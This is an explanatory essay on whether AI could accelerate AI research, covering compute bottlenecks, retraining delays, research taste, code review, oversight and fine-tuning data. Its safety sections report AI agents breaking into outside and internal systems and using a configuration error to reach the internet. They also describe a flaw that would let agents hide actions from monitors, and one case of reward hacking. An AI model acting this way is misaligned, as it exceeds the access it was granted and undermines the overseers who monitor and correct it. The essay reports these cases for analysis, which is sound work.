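The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute is a bigger problem. According to later estimates by Denain and Cheryl Wu, who worked on both papers, OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, so research compute would have been several times larger than training compute. The one-third figure comes from a report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "compute to train models" and $1 billion on "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI notes that it isn't clear what these labels mean.

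If the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute, one third, is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ are unaffected, because the error only changes the constant in the equation. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be off, and the second could be badly off. A fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data, so once the second version controls for training compute, its estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcount changed.

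One reader of an early version calculated that the method values OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at around $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Another thought a leading laboratory would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, yet laboratories spend more on chips. If that's right, the companies aren't balancing their costs as the method requires, perhaps because they can't hire good people fast enough. The model also treats all labour as equally skilled and fast, so it doesn't cover AI researchers that are cleverer or faster than people.

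With so few observations and so much guesswork, neither number deserves much confidence. The paper is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. In its model, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ.

Here A is the quality of the software, θ is a constant, F is research effort (the CES combination of labour and compute), φ describes how past progress affects further progress and λ reflects the loss when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F has a ceiling. Progress can then become explosive only if φ is above 1, in which case human researchers alone would have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which is much easier to meet. (At exactly 1 it is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute.)

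### Could software keep accelerating on the same chips?

The dispute over σ matters most for a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that such an acceleration is unlikely. It claims that if σ is 0.7, the value from American manufacturing, the acceleration would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient.

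Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis of compute bottlenecks, couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 limits the pace of progress to about five times its starting level, but research could continue at that pace for a long time and achieve a great deal. Progress would die out only if ideas also got harder to find, so that each improvement took more experiments than the last. Davidson also doubts the comparison with manufacturing, because AI researchers can run experiments at a smaller scale and a washing machine factory has no equivalent.

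Epoch AI offers two other pieces of evidence. Among the areas of software it looked at, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. And programmers have automated much of their work over the decades, first with libraries of ready-made code and then with language models, without setting off an explosion in research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the first doesn't show how strongly labour and compute complement each other, and that the second concerns the relationship between different kinds of research work, not between work and experiments. It calls the evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

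Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute and software progress might rise together because some software improvements bring larger gains at larger scale. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the amounts of compute used in 2023. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the correction of Kaplan's scaling laws contributed another 3.7. Both improvements depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the gain, counted in doublings. For small models, the improvements the team could identify came to less than 100-fold.

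If this is right, much of the apparent steady progress in algorithms came from using a few good ideas on ever larger computers. That part of the progress would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing, so past rates of progress overstate what a software-only acceleration could achieve. But a company with a huge stock of chips would still get the full large-scale benefit of another idea like the Transformer as soon as it found one.

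The reconstruction has its own weaknesses. It extrapolates far from very small models, leaves out improvements in training data because their effect is hard to estimate, and assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's.

Davidson's best reply to Epoch AI is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to research then grow during a software-only acceleration, which defeats the argument that one of them is fixed. This also weakens Whitfill and Wu's conclusion that a σ below 1 would almost certainly prevent an explosion, because they too held research compute fixed.

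A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, for example those that use 1% of a company's compute. If better software lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips, each experiment that counts still takes the same share of its compute, so it can run no more of them than before. To run more, it would have to stop making its best models more capable for a while and train equally capable ones with less compute.

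Davidson gives two responses. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. Second, algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of experiments anyone could run near the frontier fell, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. I think the first response is plausible for the many changes that work equally well at every size, but less plausible for the few that produced most of the past gains.

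The historical response is weaker than it looks, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously over that decade, which could have made up for the scarcity of large experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, total compute wouldn't grow. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the continued progress came from growing compute.

The growth of compute relative to labour also counts against low values of σ. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after 2012, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that extra chips were nearly worthless. Yet companies spend more on chips than ever and still want more. This is a good argument against a low σ in the simple version of the CES model, but it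 is much weaker against the version with frontier experiments, because the number of those hasn't grown.

A thought experiment is a stronger objection to that version. A company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and were no better than OpenAI's average employee, would surely make much slower progress. If going from those researchers to today's makes such a difference, it would be odd for the benefit to run out exactly at today's level. A sceptic can reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real laboratories are already short of them, so the benefit may be starting to run out.

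People inside the laboratories describe compute as the tighter limit. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, this implies an exponent of about 0.7 on compute, which leaves 0.3 for labour. Multiplying labour by 900 would then make progress about eight times as fast, well within the range of 1.5 to 20 that Forethought's interviewees gave. But this was an offhand guess about a whole programme, and some of the extra compute would presumably have gone into larger models instead of more experiments.

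Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, mainly because an abundant workforce could get more from the same chips by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and making every part of the software run faster. The workers could also be better. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its average. Davidson's view is a judgement about what should be possible, and nobody has tested it.

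Even so, Forethought doesn't treat a software-only explosion as the likely outcome. Davidson puts the chance at 10% to 40%, defining such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He expects compute to matter little early on and possibly a great deal later.

### Waiting for results

Some delays would remain even if a laboratory had plenty of chips. An experiment that takes a week to run still takes a week if the researcher waiting for it thinks a hundred times faster.

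The time experiments take matters most when each one depends on the one before. Suppose a line of research needs 20 experiments in a row. Each takes five days to run, and people need another five days to study the result and prepare the next one, so the whole series takes 200 days. If AI did the people's work instantly, the series would still take 100 days. To go faster, the laboratory could shorten each experiment, for example by spreading it over more chips. It could also start several possible next experiments before the last result is in, but most of these would be wasted.

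Adding more researchers has a similar problem, because they may duplicate each other's work or spend time on questions that somebody else is about to make irrelevant. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and λ represents it in Whitfill and Wu's equation. Nothing is lost if λ is 1, but if it is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in both researchers and experiments produces only ten times the progress.

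The parallel-work penalty comes on top of any shortage of compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal exponents, 900 times the labour on fixed compute makes progress 30 times as fast. With a λ of 0.5, this falls to about 5.5 times. The penalty should be smaller when the extra labour comes from faster thinking rather than more copies, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast doesn't duplicate their own work. Whitfill and Wu didn't estimate λ, and it could differ between people and AI systems. A thousand copies of one model might share results more efficiently than a thousand people, but they might also keep having the same idea.

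The longest wait is usually for the large training run. AI systems might discover a better training method within days, but if it only works on a model trained from scratch, they can't benefit from it until a new model is ready. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this would stop an acceleration or only delay it, assuming AI has fully automated AI R&D.

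The paper argues that having to retrain each generation of AI would only delay the acceleration of AI research, because better software can make training runs shorter. Suppose the first run takes 100 days and each generation of AI researchers makes training four times as efficient, which is two doublings. The laboratory could use one doubling to train a better model and the other to halve the training time. The runs would then take 100 days, 50 days, 25 days and so on, while the effective compute behind each model doubled. However many generations there were, the runs would total less than 200 days. This works only while each generation finds a fourfold improvement. If the improvements get smaller, the laboratory has to choose between better models and shorter runs.

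Retraining could still delay the acceleration substantially. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, if the initial training run lasts 100 days, the acceleration takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than 10 months in total. If the initial run lasts 30 days, the acceleration takes about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. Only very extreme assumptions give shorter totals. Forethought's theoretical analysis found smaller delays because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as the acceleration approaches, so the runs are already very short when it begins.

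A lot depends on how long training runs are when AI takes over the research. A company that expects rapid progress has a reason to keep them short, since a model that takes 100 days to train may be out of date by the time it is finished. But a shorter run on the same chips uses less computation and produces a weaker model. A company can also make some improvements without training a new model from scratch, by giving an existing model further training or better software tools. And the old model can keep doing research while the new one trains.

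Forethought's analysis, which it calls a rough research note, mainly covers training time. Testing a new model also takes time, and better training software doesn't automatically shorten that. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research is short compared with a 100-day training run, but in the example above, the wait would be longer than the run by the fourth generation.

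## Human direction, judgement and review

At the leading laboratories, people still make most of the decisions about which experiments are worth the computing time and what the results mean. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used AI agents up to mid-August. Following a scheme from Epoch AI, it divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Researchers used agents more for every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

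That share would be small even if agents planned very well, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. OpenAI's account of who makes which decisions is better evidence. In that account, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also correct agents that go wrong partway through a task.

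People do some of this work because AI is bad at it, and some because the companies don't want to hand it over. As models improve, the work that AI does badly should shrink, but the work that people keep for safety may grow, because a more capable model can do more damage.

### Research taste

Research taste covers choosing experiments, judging their results and knowing when to give up on an approach. Anthropic says people are still better at this than Claude.

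Taste matters so much because experiments are expensive. Roughly,

progress = number of experiments × share that lead to an improvement × average size of the improvement.

Chips and coding speed mostly determine how many experiments a laboratory can run. Taste in choosing experiments multiplies the progress they yield, by raising the share that succeed and the size of the gains. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and 10 of those its researchers choose lead to improvements. If an AI system chose instead and only 4 led to equally large improvements, the laboratory would make 60% less progress and would need 250 experiments to catch up. Even if the AI's labour were free, the laboratory would be worse off letting it choose until its judgement was nearly as good as the researchers'.

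Poor judgement about which ideas to test matters much less when each test is quick and uses little compute. An agent trying to make a small training program run faster can test hundreds of changes and keep whatever works. But if each test occupies thousands of chips for a week, somebody has to reject most ideas before anyone tries them.

There is little direct evidence of how much taste is worth. Taste presumably accounts for part of the sixfold difference in the survey Davidson cites, but the survey question covered every kind of skill.

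### When agents direct the research

The experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio describes tests AI systems' judgement more directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

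One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on running the model. They also had a virtual computer, web access and a separate allowance for experiments on graphics chips. The papers' authors helped set budgets that they thought would be enough to answer the questions.

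The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

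The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents had more trouble judging them. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the results were disappointing, and settled for something weaker. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to find could not exist, an inference one grader called "a huge leap".

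AI reviewers read the agents' drafts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in some 15 rounds of revision. The tool raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all much alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

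Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on table data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding software. This agent found a dataset with a real change, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to scale one up. It produced another paper with inadequate experiments and nothing new.

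The study covered only two questions, which is a small sample. The graders had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's designers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. These limitations don't easily explain why the agents ignored repeated warnings while they still had time and money. The results are good evidence of a weakness in the agents of mid-2026, but they can't show how long it will last.

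### Whether easy improvements add up

Agents do much better when a score shows whether a change has helped. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases where agents beat skilled people, including one where the agents sped up the training of a language model about as capable as GPT-2. A sceptic can accept these results and still expect little acceleration, because the improvements may be the easy ones and may not combine into larger gains.

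One reason is that small gains often overlap. If 20 independent changes each made training 3% more efficient, together they would make it 81% more efficient. If half of them duplicated the others, the gain would be 34%. Gundlach and colleagues found a large overlap of this kind in their experiments. A change may also work less well on models or tests other than the one the agent used to find it, as in Anthropic's April 2026 trial.

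Research also builds on what people learn from failure, and current agents seem poor at learning from it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which Epoch AI researchers had leading models play a complex board game 30 times and keep notes on what they learned. The models did not improve.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, Anthropic expects people to spend most of their time on the small share of the work that sets direction, and so to steer far more research. If setting direction is 5% of the work, the speed-up could reach 20 times under Amdahl's law, as long as chips and other inputs keep up.

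Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the past gains to two big changes, so the historical record supports Anthropic's view less than it might seem to. But many small improvements to training data, which they didn't measure, may also have contributed. To settle the argument, a laboratory would have to combine its agents' discoveries in a large training run and measure how much of the predicted gain remained.

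### How much steering agents need inside the laboratories

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to the same announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks from the previous six months that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so tasks of several days probably need more still. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or a rescue, so the figure is a better guide to how often agents need people than to how much of people's time they take up.

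Human research interns also need direction, and Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*) that he would choose GPT-5.6 over an intern for most tasks. Agents are also available in much larger numbers. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than the people did. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If the number of agents keeps growing and each agent needs as much intervention as before, the people directing them will run out of time.

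OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. That would require the judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

Anthropic tracks the same change with its R&D Automation Index, which it published in September. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions that matter most here:

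| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | more than 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | none |

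In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

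Claude rated its own contribution. A separate evaluator can catch some mistakes, but it may overrate Claude's work too, and neither can assess work that nobody recorded. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only a rating error, though the exact share is uncertain. The definition of "leads" also assumes that a person supplies the prompt. Claude could lead every task at Anthropic while people still chose all of them, so the index mainly measures how much of the execution AI has taken over.

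### Signs that AI's judgement is improving

Anthropic has tried to measure taste more directly. It collected 129 moments from work sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

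Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better taste than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, since they were all tested on the same moments. Even this improvement could partly reflect a Claude judge's bias towards the way newer Claude models write. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

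The best result for optimists is Anthropic's April 2026 trial, in which agents far outperformed two human researchers. People supplied the problem and the scoring rules, and the agents then proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The scoring rules may explain why these agents succeeded and those in the shadow evaluations failed. The agents in Anthropic's trial could get a numerical score for any idea, so they lost little by trying poor ones, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant a bad idea or a bad test. Well-designed scoring lets agents apply some of the researchers' taste thousands of times. How far this can go depends on how many important research questions have answers a computer can score, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much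 of frontier AI development consists of such questions.

AI judges could score answers to questions that now need a human judge. If a model can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, a laboratory could use the model's verdicts to train models to do better research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, which is encouraging, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

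Anthropic suggests that taste may be an ordinary capability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. It also concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The evidence so far fits steady improvement on small decisions and much less progress on recognising when a whole project has failed.

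### Checking the work

Code review has a more predictable limit, because a person can read only so much in a day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools, though it is not an AI laboratory.

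| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Some of the doubling would have happened without AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that the tools raised a developer's output 1.46-fold, and two alternative methods gave smaller effects. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

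If the company had kept its old review standard and workload per reviewer, its output could have grown only as fast as its pool of reviewers, about 1.5-fold. It got past the bottleneck by accepting less human checking. This seems to have done no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and authors weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss defects nobody has noticed yet, and they don't show whether the staff still understand their own software.

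Public code from AI developers gives less clear evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it. In another study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review of any kind, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

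Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review can catch some bugs that people miss. The test can't show whether it would also catch the bugs that people now find, which a company needs to know before it lets AI review replace human review.

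Human attention is even scarcer in monitoring agents. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint. Software checks each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. This oversight doesn't slow research much because software does nearly all of it, but people have to rely on that software to identify the most serious transcripts.

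### Control that people keep for safety

Models can improve enough to work without human help, but that improvement alone doesn't give a company good reason to trust them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training even though their systems could have continued.

During a test of their hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that OpenAI's next model,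 Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. As of 19 August, OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and its own safeguards.

The new safeguards continued to take up time and computing power after the pause. OpenAI told staff to stop an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security has also caused significant costs and delays for frontier research.

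But much of the computing power moved to other work. After OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59% in a week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The replacement work was presumably less valuable, or OpenAI would have done it first. Even so, a pause on one model sets a laboratory back less than that model's idle time would suggest.

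OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. AI can therefore speed up some of the safety work that holds AI research back.

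People still have to check what AI systems produce. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

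Anthropic stopped its external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents that led to this. In three cases, Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside company had set up a test environment incorrectly. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was allowed to use the internet but took unauthorised actions there. The models' usual safeguards against hacking were deliberately switched off in all of these tests.

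Companies can also keep control by limiting what a model will do. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A weak result from the restricted model would have been poor evidence of how skilled the unrestricted version inside the company was.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and neither stopped all research. At the current pace of progress, that is a modest delay. If research went ten times as fast, an 11-day pause would hold up as much progress as a pause of nearly four months would now, and a company with competitors would have a much stronger reason to end it early.

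## Data, expert knowledge and fine-tuning

A model that excels at programming can still do badly at ordinary office work. In August 2026 Halluminate, a nine-person startup that sells practice environments to AI laboratories, published a test of seven leading models on 88 tasks based on real private equity deals. The best model averaged 51%, according to Inc. Russia. In one task the agent had to amend a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms had changed, so it had to find the latest instructions. Agents left out necessary amendments, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated figures. Halluminate has a commercial reason to show that models need more training, but deal specialists wrote and checked the tasks.

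One reason for such failures is that the internet has plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because published code is the work itself. Nobody has a comparable archive of business negotiations, so a model trained on many negotiation guides can write another guide but still negotiate badly.

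Experts also know a lot that they have never written down and may struggle to explain. Other knowledge is written down but private, such as a bank's rules for approving loans.

Models also improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. A lawyer may need hours to judge a legal brief, and a company may need years to find out whether its strategy worked. SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into its first reasoning model, o1, the largest gains came in fields with checkable answers, such as maths and code.

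### Fitting a model to a field

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task or field. In an example from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a laboratory wants its model to make good slide presentations. It might start by paying consultants and designers to make presentations and record every step. It then trains the model to predict what the expert did next, which is called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for this kind of training, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

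To practise, the model needs an environment, a simulated workplace where it can act. Here that would be a working copy of PowerPoint. Engineers build the copy and experts write the tasks. Each task has a prompt, such as a request to turn a report into ten slides, and a grader that scores the result. The grader can be a simple program if there is one correct answer. For slides, it might be another language model that follows the experts' scoring guide, or rubric.

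Some environments are entire fictional companies. The data company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer with accounts, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*.

Developers can build coding environments from existing records. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated process that started with 450,000 pull requests from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the process then ran the project's tests before and after the programmer's fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failed test passed afterwards, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before. Only 21,336 tasks, about 5%, passed this and the other filters.

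In reinforcement learning the model attempts each task many times, for example 64. The training procedure compares the scores and makes the approaches behind the better attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^64.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to 6%. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments for an article in Epoch AI's newsletter. Several of them wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. Once it solves a task about 70% of the time, a laboratory might replace it with a harder one.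 Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that environments have to get about twice as difficult every six to eight months to remain useful for the leading models.

The laboratory then tests the model on tasks it hasn't practised. A high training score may only mean that the model has found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In one coding test, a model looked at later versions of the project that contained the fix. Even a genuine solution may not be good enough to use. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

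### What the training costs

Most of these prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Computing power per task, over its lifetime | about $2,400 |

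The last figure is an estimate from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task and five runs cost $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has an interest in its conclusion that laboratories should pay more for good ones. But the argument is sound if data and compute are complements, because training on a bad task wastes compute.

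As a rough illustration, suppose a job needs one $300,000 environment and 500 tasks, each costing $1,000 plus $2,400 of compute. The total is $2 million, so covering 1,000 jobs would cost $2 billion, about a tenth of OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2026. A real job may need many more environments, but laboratories could probably afford a lot of them.

Getting enough good tasks is harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is difficult. Some contractors may have a language model do the job. But Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading laboratories, thinks the experts themselves are scarce. He said so in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer. His company needs people who are very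 good at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and few people are. He warned that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

The industry has grown very fast anyway. By January 2026, more than 35 companies were selling environments. Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks and grade answers, reached annualised revenue of $2 billion by June, double its level four months earlier. Surge AI's revenue is reportedly around $1 billion a year. Snorkel AI's annualised revenue rose from $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

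Annualised revenue overstates the industry's size. Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Companies in the industry also sell evaluations and simpler kinds of data, so only part of their revenue comes from environments.

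Businesses outside AI are starting to fine-tune models for their own work. Brendan Foody claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that a business can fine-tune an openly available model with a fraction of the resources a frontier laboratory needs. Foody runs Mercor, which sells data for fine-tuning.

### How much models learn from each example

Models need so many tasks because they have low sample efficiency, meaning they learn little from each example. Forethought says language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. It cites no study, but a rough calculation supports the lower figure. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of 20. A model trained on 15 trillion words has processed 100,000 times as many.

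This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because it ends up knowing far more facts than any person, and because people also learn from sight and touch. Transformer compares a teenager, who needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more. But the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, and the public would not accept robot taxis that drove only as well as a teenager.

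For a particular job, a more useful measure is how quickly a trained model improves at an unfamiliar task. Through in-context learning, models can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in their instructions, with no further training. This takes far fewer examples than training, but it is less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods. Models' failure to improve at Epoch AI's board game also suggests that they are far behind people at learning on the job.

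It is also unclear whether sample efficiency is rising much. Reed attributes most measured algorithmic progress to better data, and Forethought agrees that better data may account for a large part of it.

### Data for automating AI research

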